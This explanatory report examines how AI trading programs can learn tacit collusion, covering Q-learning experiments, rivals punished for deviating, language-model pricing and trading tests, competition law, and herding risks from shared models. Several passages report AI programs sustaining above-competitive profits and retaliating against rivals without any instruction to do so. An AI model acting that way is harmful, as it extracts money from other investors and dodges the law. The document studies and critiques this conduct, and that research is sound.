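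People are also hard to forecast because, unlike clouds, they can learn about the forecast and react to it. Dubarle made this point about polls in 1948, and the best measurements of the effect come from investors. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academics had claimed could predict share returns. After each study's data ended but before its publication, the average return from trading on the pattern was 26 per cent lower than in the study, probably in large part because some patterns were partly luck. After publication, the return was 58 per cent lower than in the study, which suggests that investors had read the research and traded on it. A program trained on data from the original decades would have learned those patterns accurately but overestimated their later returns.

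## How trading systems can learn to collude

Equally good forecasters lose much of their profit if they compete with each other. In Kyle's model of a market with one round of trading, two of them would together earn 6 per cent more if they traded as one, and ten would earn 74 per cent more. Traders who agreed to do this would be forming a cartel. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines whether trading programs could arrive at learned collusion, which means sustaining profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication.

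The idea that trading systems can learn to collude came from research on the prices of ordinary goods. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products, and prices settled above the competitive level. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) recounts that when the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival retaliated for a while before both drifted back up. Traders find it much harder than shops to tell whether a rival has stopped colluding, because they can't see the rival's price, only a market price that random orders also move.

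The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the trading study as a working paper in July 2025. By then, according to Dou and colleagues, the *American Economic Review* had invited them to revise and resubmit it. A version from March 2025 gives the detailed results.

### Four kinds of trader

Two programs play the informed traders. In each round, they learn exactly what an asset will be worth when it expires at the end of that round. Dou and colleagues have in mind hedge funds that trade options and futures close to expiry. Noise traders place a random order, as in Kyle's model.

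The new group is the "information-insensitive investors". They buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, without asking what the price might reveal. Some are small investors who trade on chart patterns. Others are pension funds that buy more protection when it is cheap. With p₀ as the average value and p as the price, they buy

z = −ξ(p − p₀)

where ξ measures how strongly they react to the price. The market maker sees the total order y from the programs and the noise traders. It then sets the price that minimises the expected value of

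(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

The first term is the cost of holding whatever the others don't take. The second is a penalty for setting a price far from the true value v, weighted by θ, which stays at 0.1 throughout. When ξ is large, the market maker mainly balances orders and sets the price at about p₀ + y/ξ regardless of what the orders imply about v, so price efficiency is low. When ξ is near zero, the price is the market maker's best estimate of v, as in Kyle's model. The simulated market maker has to work out its pricing rule from records of the last 10,000 rounds.

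In the main experiments ξ is 500, and the noise orders have a standard deviation (σᵤ) of either 0.1 or 100. A program's typical order is a little over 100 units, so the noise is less than a thousandth of one program's order in the "low noise" setting and nearly as large as an order in the "high noise" setting.

### What the programs see and how they learn

Each program chooses one of 15 order sizes based on the asset's value in this round, its value in the last round, and the last round's price. It has no access to its rival's orders and cannot send messages, and its instructions don't mention a rival. With ten possible asset values and 31 price levels, its table holds 46,500 estimates, one for each order size in each combination of the two asset values and the price.

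After each round the program updates one of these estimates by the Q-learning rule, with its trading profit as the reward. The learning rate is 0.01, so each update closes 1 per cent of the gap between the estimate and the new result. The weight on future rewards is 0.95, so later profits count heavily. The program's order affects the price, which affects the situation it faces next. Its estimates can therefore come to reflect that taking more profit now reduces profit later, even though the program has no explanation of why this happens.

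At first the programs mostly choose at random. Random choices become rarer over time, but each order size still gets about 1.3 million random trials. A run ends when neither program has changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds each.

### How much the programs gained

The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader could gain by changing its order alone. With two traders, each orders (v − p₀)/3λ, where λ is again the price rise per unit of net buying. The collusive benchmark is a perfect cartel that maximises joint profit, in which each orders (v − p₀)/4λ. An index places actual profit between the two:

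Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the quiet market the index averaged about 0.75, which the benchmark formulas convert into orders and prices. The gap in the table is the difference between the asset's average value and its true value.

| | Order per program for each unit of gap | Share of the gap that the price closes | Profit per program |
|---|---|---|---|
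| Competition | 167 | 67% | 49 |
| What the programs learned | 146 | 58% | 54 |
| Perfect cartel | 125 | 50% | 55 |

At an index of 0.75, the programs earned only about 10 per cent more than they would have by competing. Even a perfect cartel of two would earn just 12.5 per cent more. A larger group has more to gain from colluding, because competition among many traders leaves little profit, but collusion may also be harder to sustain. In the quiet market, the index fell as the number of programs rose from four to nine.

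The index was high when noise was very low or very high, and lower in between, because the programs restrained their trading in two different ways.

### Punishing a rival that trades too much

In the quiet market, each program behaved as if it were enforcing restraint on the other. The researchers showed this by taking programs that had finished learning and forcing one to place a larger order than usual for a single round. That program made more money in that round, at the other's expense. In the next round both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. After that they went back to trading with restraint.

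Price changes triggered the punishment. The researchers also left both programs alone and moved the price themselves with an unexpected noise order. When that order was about 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order size, the programs did not react. At 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent they reacted strongly, and by about the same amount each time. This matches a theory of cartels that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, in which members who cannot see each other's sales start a price war whenever the market price crosses a threshold. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the index dropped to zero, which is the best evidence that punishment kept profits high.

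Trading programs can learn to carry out a threat without having any concept of a threat, and Dou and colleagues explain informally how this happens. While two programs trade at random, large orders do better on average than small ones, so both come to prefer large orders in every situation. They then compete, the price moves a long way each round, and they learn that profits are poor after a big price move.

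In a round that follows a calm price, a large order earns well at once but leads to the poor situation, so its estimate slowly falls. The estimate for a small order stays where it was, since neither program is placing any. If the two estimates start at 100 and 95, a program switches to small orders once the first falls below 95. When both have switched, the price stays calm, small orders earn well, and the programs keep placing them. After a big price move, large orders still have the highest estimate, so the programs still place them, and this leftover habit acts as the punishment.

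The scheme works only if the price reveals what a rival did, so it needs very little noise. In the experiments it prevailed while the standard deviation of noise orders was below about 2.7 units, between 2 and 3 per cent of one program's usual order. It also needs low price efficiency. If the market maker studies orders for information, informed traders have to keep theirs small relative to the noise, or the price will reveal what they know. The price then mostly reflects noise orders, and a program cannot tell a rival's oversized order from heavy noise trading. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders could not sustain this kind of punishment in such a market.

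These conditions seem demanding to me. They involve one informed program whose order is 40 times the typical noise, whereas in Kyle's model the informed trader's typical order is only as large as the noise traders'. Some thinly traded contracts may come closer to the 40-fold ratio on quiet days.

### Giving up on bold orders too soon

The programs stopped punishing each other when there was more noise or when the market maker priced efficiently. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, it made extra money for a round and then returned to its usual order, while the other did not react. But profits remained well above the competitive level, because both programs had wrongly learned to avoid large orders.

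Suppose a large order earns 12 on average and a small one earns 10, and a program has both estimates right. In one round noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same time, the price jumps, and the large order loses 40. If the learning rate is 0.1 and future rewards don't count, the estimate for the large order falls to

12 + 0.1 × (−40 − 12) = 6.8

The program now rates the small order higher. It will place the large one again only in random trials, which become rare, so a low estimate caused by bad luck can persist. If good luck pushes an estimate too high, the program keeps placing that order, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. This bias affects large orders most, because the same jump in price costs more when the order is larger. Dou and colleagues call the effect over-pruning and describe the outcome as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

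A trader that trades cautiously loses business to one that trades aggressively. But when both trade cautiously, each leaves the price further from the true value, and the other profits from that.

Other experiments confirm that this is a different process from punishment. In the quiet market, programs that gave more weight to future profits colluded more, as one would expect if the prospect of future losses kept them from competing. In the noisy market, that weight made almost no difference, but the learning rate mattered. Programs that learned very slowly averaged out their bad luck, and their profits fell most of the way back to the competitive level.

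The March 2025 version reports that the index rose in the noisy market as more programs joined. It presents this as agreeing with theory, but the proposition it cites predicts a fall. Given this discrepancy, it would be unwise to conclude from the result that learned collusion survives in a crowded market.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

Which investors the programs profit from depends on the noise. These are the average gains and losses with ξ at 500. The market maker roughly broke even each time.

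| Standard deviation of noise orders | Two programs together | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +108 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +108 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +109 | +16 | −125 |

The chart-followers and pension funds bear the whole loss in the quiet market but make money in the noisiest one, because the noise traders there push the price so far in the wrong direction that even crudely buying low and selling high is profitable. When ξ is small, the noise traders bear most of the loss.

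Most of these losses would occur without collusion. Two competing programs would still take about 98 from the other investors, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108. A pension fund in this market should worry more about trading against someone who knows the asset's value than about whether there are one or two such traders, or whether two would collude.

Prices also become less informative because the programs trade less on their information. The price closes 58 per cent of the gap to the true value instead of 67. Dou and colleagues find that liquidity, measured by how little the market maker's holdings change when a noise order arrives, falls too. Price impact, the more usual measure, changes little when ξ is 500, since λ stays close to 1/ξ whatever the programs do. In a market like Kyle's, a perfect cartel of two would raise price impact by about 6 per cent.

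### Objections to the experiment

The investor and columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages. He asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" and points out that there is no agreement, communication or intent according to the paper's own abstract.

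The paper defines collusion by behaviour instead of intent: profits must be above the competitive level, and a participant must be able to gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. Over-pruning meets this definition, and investors lose money whatever it is called. But I think Brown is right that "collusion" is a misleading name for it, because the programs don't deter each other and each would trade more if its learning were more accurate. His complaint is weaker against the programs that punish, since they keep each other in line as cartel members do, but without communicating.

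A more practical objection is that the programs are much simpler than real trading systems, which use far more data than three numbers and, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge, may not rely on Q-learning alone. They offer their study as a proof of concept and say they kept the programs simple to make collusion harder. When they gave the programs longer histories of prices and orders, punishment became more effective and profits rose.

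That responds better to doubts about whether trading programs can learn to collude than to doubts about how long they would need. At one round per second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of trading on an American exchange, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. A firm can train its program faster in a simulated market, but the rivals in it would be simulated too. Real rivals also change their programs, and the rules of real markets do not stay the same for years.

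In the main experiments the two programs also had identical settings, which rival firms would not normally have. Dou and colleagues therefore tried every pairing of four learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1. In the quiet market collusion largely survived. In the noisy one the average profits remained high for most pairs, but a program that learned more accurately took advantage of a cruder one. These are the index values for the two extremes, where a value above 1 means earning more than a member of a perfect cartel:

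| | Rival learns crudely (0.1) | Rival learns accurately (0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Program learns crudely (0.1) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Program learns accurately (0.001) | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A firm earns more with the accurate program whatever its rival does, but if both firms upgrade, both end up at 0.2 instead of 0.8. The paper argues that the programs can learn to avoid this outcome. When the programs could choose their own learning rates as well as their orders, both tended to settle on crude learning rates.

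I doubt the firms' owners would be so restrained. High-frequency traders weren't when they competed on speed. A firm that can hire a better mathematician will probably do so, whatever its trading program has learned. If so, collusion through over-pruning should be fragile wherever firms can improve their systems cheaply and keep the improvement secret.

The most serious gap is the lack of evidence from real financial markets. Dou and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice, but they have no comparable study of traders. They mention a claim by Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that high-frequency trading machines already showed signs of co-operating, but this was his impression rather than a measurement. They also cite work by Chen, Peng and Zhou suggesting that AI-driven strategies earn most of their profits from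 small investors who follow charts. That agrees with their simulations, but programs that competed with each other would also profit from those investors.

Field evidence of collusion would be hard to collect. In the simulation, the researchers know the asset's true value, so they can calculate competitive profits. A regulator does not know what a hedge fund knew when it traded, so it cannot tell from high profits alone whether the fund colluded or forecast very well.

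### Experiments with newer kinds of AI

Later studies have tested whether more advanced programs collude, and whether they punish rivals that stop colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) argues that profits alone cannot show punishment. The researchers make an exact copy of a running market, including the random draws still to come, and force one trader in the copy to stop colluding for a round. Any difference in the rival's later behaviour must then be a response. Programs that the researchers had instructed to punish did respond, so the test can detect punishment.

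In the trading market that Tran and Yu describe, Q-learning programs mostly failed to punish a rival for trading more aggressively. At ordinary noise levels, the programs cut their trading most of the way to a cartel's level, but when one of them traded more, its rival did not respond and the deviation was profitable. Programs that considered only the current round, and so could not be deterred by punishment, held back even more. At low noise the rival responded weakly, and trading more was still profitable. These results support the over-pruning account. They do not contradict Dou and colleagues' finding of punishment in a low-noise market, because Tran and Yu's market has no information-insensitive investors, and in the theory punishment cannot last without them.

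They also tested language models, in one case training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. In one version of the market, its profits were about 15 per cent above the competitive level, as high as a cartel's. But it had only learned to order a number of units equal to the value shown in its prompt, and it did the same when it had no rival. In a market with less noise trading, the same rule earned profits that looked competitive, so a regulator who judged by profits alone would have accused it of collusion only in the first market.

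Language models given instructions but no special training did no better. None of those acting as traders punished a rival unless told to, and they earned no more than competitive profits. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, traded almost exactly as competition theory predicts.

Punishment was easier to find when the models set prices for goods. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10 per cent price cut in full, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Its responses mentioned price wars or retaliation 46 per cent of the time. Other models' responses mentioned them too, but those models never retaliated, so a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of collusion.

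A small model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, but not to punish price cuts. Another, trained against a rival that cheated, learned to match price cuts. When two copies of the second model competed, they charged about twice their costs, and in four of nine training runs they punished a 10 per cent cut enough to make it unprofitable. Nobody had trained them to collude, and their high prices were a by-product of learning to handle a cheat. The models were small and the training short, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest systems could learn.

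Deep learning has produced clearer punishment in a different trading task. Two programs must each sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Selling pushes the price down for both, so competing programs sell early, although both would do better by selling at an even pace. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), an early study, found that programs given only the current state of the market stayed close to the competitive result. Programs that could also use recent prices and their own past orders beat that result more often and for longer.

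*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* then tested whether trading programs punish each other for deviating. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of programs, and all ten pairs sold at lower cost than competition would allow. When the researchers forced one program to make the first trade of a profitable deviation, the other sold faster over the next few steps. In all 10,000 comparisons, this cost the first program more than it had gained. The punishing program lost almost nothing.

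These programs needed only 40,000 practice sales of ten steps each. That total of 400,000 steps is a fiftieth of the shortest run in the Q-learning experiments, so the objection about time is weaker for modern methods. The objection about noise still stands, because the researchers had set random price movements to practically zero. The programs also had no private information to exploit. They were saving on the cost of selling, which is a smaller gain than the profits Kyle's informed traders compete for.

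Programs on opposite sides of a trade can also push prices away from fundamentals. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker and a trader who both hold the asset and learn to increase the value of their holdings, so a higher price makes both richer on paper. The paper proves that a common learning method will lead them, without communicating, to strategies that keep the price rising above its fundamental value. Their gains depend on valuing their holdings at the latest price, which they might not get if they both tried to sell.

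### Why competition law fits poorly

Competition law mostly treats collusion as something people agree to do. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also covers looser co-ordination, which it calls "concerted practices". Even then, authorities look for some contact between the firms. A firm may normally watch the market and adapt to what its rivals do, because firms also do this when they compete.

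Investigators of human cartels look for meetings, messages and witnesses. They would find none if two firms' programs had learned to punish each other. Each firm could truthfully say that it had told its program to maximise the firm's own profit and had never contacted the other firm. Its engineers might not know that the program punishes the other firm's program. Trading records would also rarely show punishment, because the programs would seldom have to carry out a threat that works.

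The law could instead define collusion as keeping prices high through a scheme of reward and punishment, whether or not anyone had agreed to it. Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, raised this possibility in 2018. Proving such collusion against people would be almost impossible, since nobody can rerun a meeting to see how a manager would have reacted. It is more practical with programs, because an authority that obtained the code could run two copies in a simulated market, force one to abandon the high price, and watch how the other responds, as Tran and Yu did. They concede that the simulation would have to resemble the real market, and that publishing the test tells designers what an auditor would look for.

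Harrington's definition would cover punishment but not over-pruning. A court can order a firm to stop retaliating against its rivals, but it is much harder to see what order would correct a program that trades too cautiously. No law requires a trader to use everything it knows, and a firm that trades timidly because of bad luck in training has harmed itself as well as the market. Better training methods would fix the problem, and the firm already has a reason to adopt them, at least if it expects its rivals to stay as they are.

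The existing rules fit best where people have made a traceable choice. Engineers might discover that their program punishes rivals and keep it for that reason, but a court would still need evidence of some understanding with the other firm. Such evidence is easier to find when competitors share a supplier. American lawyers call it a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy when competitors co-ordinate through that supplier rather than directly. Dou and colleagues suggest that trading firms which build on similar underlying models could end up in a comparable position, deliberately or by accident. If the firms bought the supplier's program on the understanding that it would keep them from competing, investigators would have contracts and emails to read. If they bought it only because it was good, there would again be no agreement for investigators to find.

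## What happens when many firms rely on the same models

Firms that buy the same program simply because it is good can still end up making the same trades at the same time. This is correlated behaviour, in which many firms act alike because they have similar models, data or suppliers. Unlike the members of a cartel, these firms may all lose money from acting alike. The program's supplier influences the market, perhaps unknowingly, even though it places no orders.

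### How one loss spreads

Suppose twenty funds use the same model to estimate how much they could lose. Because the estimates agree, the funds hold similar shares and borrow similar amounts against them. Bad news lowers the shares' price by 1 per cent. The model raises its estimate of risk for every fund at the same moment, and they all sell. Their selling lowers the price again, and because the model calculates risk from recent prices, this second fall appears to confirm the higher estimate.

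In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) distinguish exogenous risk, which a model can measure from past prices, from endogenous risk, which comes from investors reacting to each other. They think AI will be excellent at measuring exogenous risk but much worse at spotting endogenous risk, which mostly becomes visible in a crisis.

Borrowing forces the funds to sell when prices fall. Suppose each fund has $100 million of its own and has borrowed $300 million, so it holds shares worth four times its own money, the most it is allowed. A 1 per cent fall in the shares costs it $4 million and leaves it with $96 million of its own. It may now hold only $384 million of shares, but it has $396 million, so it must sell $12 million. In general, a fund that keeps its holdings at L times its own money has to sell L − 1 dollars of shares for every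 dollar it loses.

If the funds together hold H dollars of the same shares, and each dollar of selling lowers the price by a fraction k, a fall of 1 per cent causes a further fall of f per cent, where

f = (L − 1)Hk

Suppose selling $100 million of the shares lowers their price by 0.2 per cent. That fall causes another round of selling, which lowers the price again, and so on. If each fall is f times the one before and f is below 1, the falls shrink and their total is the first fall divided by 1 − f.

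| Funds holding the same shares | First forced sale | Further fall it causes | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 million | 0.02% | 1.02% |
| 20 | $240 million | 0.48% | 1.9% |
| 30 | $360 million | 0.72% | 3.6% |
| 40 | $480 million | 0.96% | 25% |

The last row is too extreme to take literally, because other investors would start buying long before the price fell that far. But each fund has the same shares and debt in all four rows, so a supervisor who inspected the funds one at a time could not tell the safe market from the dangerous one.

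### A hundred firms that count as two

People often assume that a market with many firms is protected against any one firm's mistakes. That is true only if the firms make different mistakes. Suppose N firms estimate the value of a tonne of wheat, each with a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two firms' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

More firms shrink the second term but do nothing to the first. If each firm is typically wrong by €10:

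| Correlation between errors | Error of 10 firms' average | Error of 100 firms' average | Number of independent firms that would do as well as the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €3.20 | €1.00 | 100 |
| 0.2 | €5.30 | €4.60 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | €7.40 | €7.10 | 2 |
| 1 | €10.00 | €10.00 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred firms are about as accurate together as two independent ones, and another thousand firms would hardly help.

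The effect on sudden selling is larger still. Suppose twenty funds each use a model that gives a false sell signal on one day in twenty. If the errors are independent, ten or more funds will sell on the same day about once in 88 million trading days, or roughly once in 350,000 years. If the funds share one model, all twenty will sell on the same day about once a month. The average number of false signals is one a day in both cases.

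### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds suddenly lost money at the same time, although the American share market ended the week slightly higher. These funds bought shares that their models rated cheap and sold short roughly equal amounts of those rated expensive, so that market-wide rises and falls would cancel out. One of the best known, Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund, lost about 30 per cent in a week, and Goldman and other investors put in $3 billion to support it.

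Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to reconstruct the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). They couldn't see what the funds held, so they calculated what a simple strategy of the same general type would have earned at the actual prices. Each day the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. They also calculated the results for a fund that bought $4 of shares and sold short another $4 for each dollar of its own money.

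| August 2007 | Strategy's return | Return on the fund's own money |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

A fund that followed the strategy would have lost about a quarter of its money if it gave up on Thursday night, but only about 7 per cent if it held on until Friday night.

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund had to sell its shares quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and buying back the shares it had sold short raised their prices. Both movements hurt every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then reached their loss limits and sold as well. A fund's forecasting model would have rated the fallen shares an even better bargain than before, but the fund's risk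 limits required it to sell them.

This account is an inference, because Khandani and Lo never identified the first seller. The best evidence for it is Friday's rebound, since there would have been no reason for prices to recover so fast if bad news about the companies had caused the fall. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades and found signs that funds had been selling since July. They also concluded that market makers had pulled back starting on 8 August, which reduced liquidity when the funds most needed it. Many market makers pulled back again in the crash of May 2010.

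The funds had built their models separately and kept them secret, but they resembled each other because their researchers had read the same academic papers and tested ideas on much the same price and accounting data. Competition had also made them fragile. The simple strategy's average return fell from 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, before trading costs, and a fund whose returns shrink like that has to borrow more to satisfy its investors. This kind of collapse can therefore happen without a shared supplier, although one would presumably make the funds' holdings more alike.

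### BlackRock's Aladdin

The usual example of a shared supplier is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. It built a system called Aladdin to run its own investments, and since about 2000 has sold it to other firms, including some of its main competitors. Aladdin records everything a client owns, estimates what it is worth, sends orders to the market and checks that they obey the client's rules. It also estimates risk, such as how much a pension fund would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point or if the 2008 financial crisis happened again.

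The *Financial Times* calculated in 2020, when BlackRock no longer published a total, that about a third of Aladdin's roughly 240 clients together had $21.6 trillion on the platform. That figure measures the money Aladdin keeps track of, and much of that money would not move in response to Aladdin's calculations. Vanguard and State Street, which both use Aladdin, mostly run funds that copy a share index. These funds have to hold the shares in the index, however risky they look.

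Critics fear that the many investors who assess risk with BlackRock's Aladdin system will all sell at the same time. BlackRock has long replied that Aladdin does not make investment decisions or tell clients what to buy. Clients choose their own assumptions and scenarios, set their own limits, and often use other sources of analysis. They also have different goals, so an insurer that must pay pensions in thirty years may be glad to buy bonds that a hedge fund has to sell.

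I find this reply convincing about what clients choose to buy, but less so about what they overlook. If the standard model underestimates the losses on some type of mortgage, clients with quite different goals could all hold too much of it, and would all find out at about the same time. Changing the assumptions helps only if a client already suspects they are wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that people who come to depend on an AI adviser will in effect let it decide. They were writing about financial authorities, but a busy risk manager could easily do the same.

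To find out whether Aladdin's users act alike, a researcher would need to compare firms' trades before and after they adopted it, especially in weeks of falling prices, with those of similar firms that never did. Those records belong to the clients, and neither they nor BlackRock publishes them. The platform's size shows that BlackRock could influence many firms at once, but it is weak evidence that BlackRock has done so. BlackRock's power over its clients is easier to see, because replacing a system that keeps a firm's books and places its orders is slow and risky.

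### Data vendors, cloud firms and model developers

A bank that avoids Aladdin may still depend on the same companies as its rivals. Danielsson and Uthemann explain that AI analysis tends to have few suppliers because it needs computing power, skilled staff and data, all of which are scarce. A firm that already has them can serve another customer cheaply, while a newcomer has to buy everything first. They expect this to leave a few large vendors and a "monoculture", in which firms using the same models all borrow and buy in good times and sell in bad ones.

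They also worry about mergers between data vendors, and think neither competition authorities nor financial supervisors have fully understood the danger. An error in a widely used dataset can mislead models that have nothing else in common. Such mergers include the London Stock Exchange Group's purchase of Refinitiv in 2021 and S&P Global's merger with IHS Markit in 2022.

A supplier that fails altogether does a different kind of damage. In April 2015 Bloomberg's terminals, which traders use for prices, news and messages, stopped working for a couple of hours. The British government postponed a £3 billion sale of short-term debt, but the outage didn't mislead anyone into selling. Financial firms also depend on cloud firms, which rent out computers and storage. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages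 at Microsoft and Google as a reason for financial firms not to rely on one provider. An outage can still hurt prices if it affects market makers, because buyers and sellers elsewhere would then have nobody to trade with.

Firms that depend on the same model developer could be disrupted by its outages or its updates. If the service goes down, they all lose the model's analysis at once. If an update makes the model rate rising debt as a greater risk, for example, many of them may turn cautious in the same week without any news to explain it. That shift would be harder to detect than an outage, which is obvious within minutes, because from the outside it looks like ordinary selling.

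Danielsson and Uthemann think financial authorities will probably use the same AI engine as the firms they supervise, and might then discover its weaknesses only after a crisis has begun. Supervisors also have few crises to learn from, since a typical rich country has a systemic one in only one year out of 43, according to figures the two cite. Authorities learned only after the 2008 crisis that the crucial information was where banks had put their risky mortgages.

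### Simulated investors who run

Language models have not yet handled large sums through a financial crisis, so researchers have tested them in simulated ones. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI programs play investors in a mutual fund. Each program decided on its own whether to stay or redeem (take its money out). If too many redeem, the fund has to sell assets and may fail, so an investor who expects the others to leave has a reason to leave first.

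What a sensible investor would do depends on the strength of the fund's investments, which economists call its fundamentals. When fundamentals are very weak, the fund fails whatever investors do. When they are very strong, it survives even if everybody redeems, so nobody should redeem. In between, each investor should do what they expect the others to do, so everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both consistent outcomes.

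Q-learning programs all redeemed together, even when fundamentals were strong enough that the fund would survive in any case. Their mistake resembles the over-pruning that Dou and colleagues found. Redeeming pays a small, certain amount, while staying usually pays more but sometimes pays nothing, so after a few bad results a program may never stay again. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. This excessive caution raised the programs' profits in Dou and colleagues' market but made all the programs in the mutual fund worse off.

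Programs based on language models never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were in the middle range, some redeemed and others did not, although the programs were identical and had received the same instructions. The researchers used another language model to sort the programs' written reasoning, and found that some expected the others to stay invested while some expected them to redeem. This counts against the simplest fear, that firms using the same model must always act alike. But it would be unwise to rely on this result, because the programs disagreed when nothing in their instructions favoured either outcome, whereas real investors can use news, rumours and falling prices to judge what others are likely to do.

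When Anand and colleagues gave each language-model investor its own slightly inaccurate information about fundamentals, the investors' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. Theory predicts this, because an investor who receives bad information can infer that the others probably did too, and so has a reason to expect them to run. The researchers suggest private information as a possible remedy for unpredictable behaviour, but it works only while fundamentals are good enough for the investors to agree on staying.

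The experiment is a better guide to how correlated behaviour can arise than to how often it will, because the game had only one fund and one choice, and no investor could buy what others were selling. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which also simulates language-model agents in simplified financial settings, includes a warning that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

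Central banks are now building a more realistic test. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to see how each kind allocates money over time and what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS says the plans also include periods of market stress and attempts to change the agents' behaviour.

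The comparison with fixed rules is a good idea because funds that follow rules can herd too, as August 2007 suggests. The important policy question is whether language models make herding worse. The announcement describes the project's aims and methods but gives no results, so for now the project shows concern about herding but provides no evidence that it occurs.

### Whether richer data would make firms disagree

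AI could plausibly make investors less alike. When analysis was expensive, small firms rented the same standard models and read the same company reports. A firm with a cheap and capable AI system can instead study satellite images, card payments or shipping records, and build a model around its own needs. Models from different developers also behave differently. In one of Nof1's contests, Qwen traded about nine times as often as Grok on the same instructions.

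Firms also have a financial reason to differ, because rivals that make different mistakes compete away less of each other's profit. A fund should therefore be willing to pay for something its rivals don't have.

But better data can make firms agree even when they use entirely different sources. Suppose each firm's forecast equals the true value plus an error of its own, independent of everyone else's. If s² is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true value, the correlation between two firms' forecasts is

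1 / (1 + s²)

When errors are as variable as the value, the correlation is 0.5. If new data halve each firm's typical error, s² falls to 0.25 and the correlation rises to 0.8. The firms agree because they are all closer to the truth, which is usually good. But agreement is dangerous when a fund or a bank is in trouble and each firm concludes that it should get out first. In the mutual-fund experiment, separate private signals likewise led the language models to converge.

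Disagreement also gives little protection to firms that must sell. The forced sales in the table require only that the funds hold the same shares and owe money against them, even though one may have bought because of satellite images and another because of the company's accounts. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) distinguishes between how varied AI agents are and how tightly their decisions are linked to placing orders. He argues that both matter more for the stability of the system than how intelligent the agents are. He has not tested this theoretical framework as a whole, but it fits August 2007, when keeping models secret and building them separately did not protect the funds that used them.

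I suspect richer data will make trading more varied on ordinary days but do less to prevent a rush to sell. It would help most where it led firms to own different assets.

### From "no systemic risk" to a warning

The Bank of England has expressed more worry about AI in its public statements over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from the use of AI in financial markets, Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall is an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. He said herding might become a systemic risk, and that the Bank's job was to monitor how the technology spread and ask whether it had missed anything.

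In January 2026 the MPs criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that the Bank would test for herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

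In June Breeden warned that agents that respond alike to the same prompts "could amplify volatility in stress". She added that investors were still using AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. In November Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

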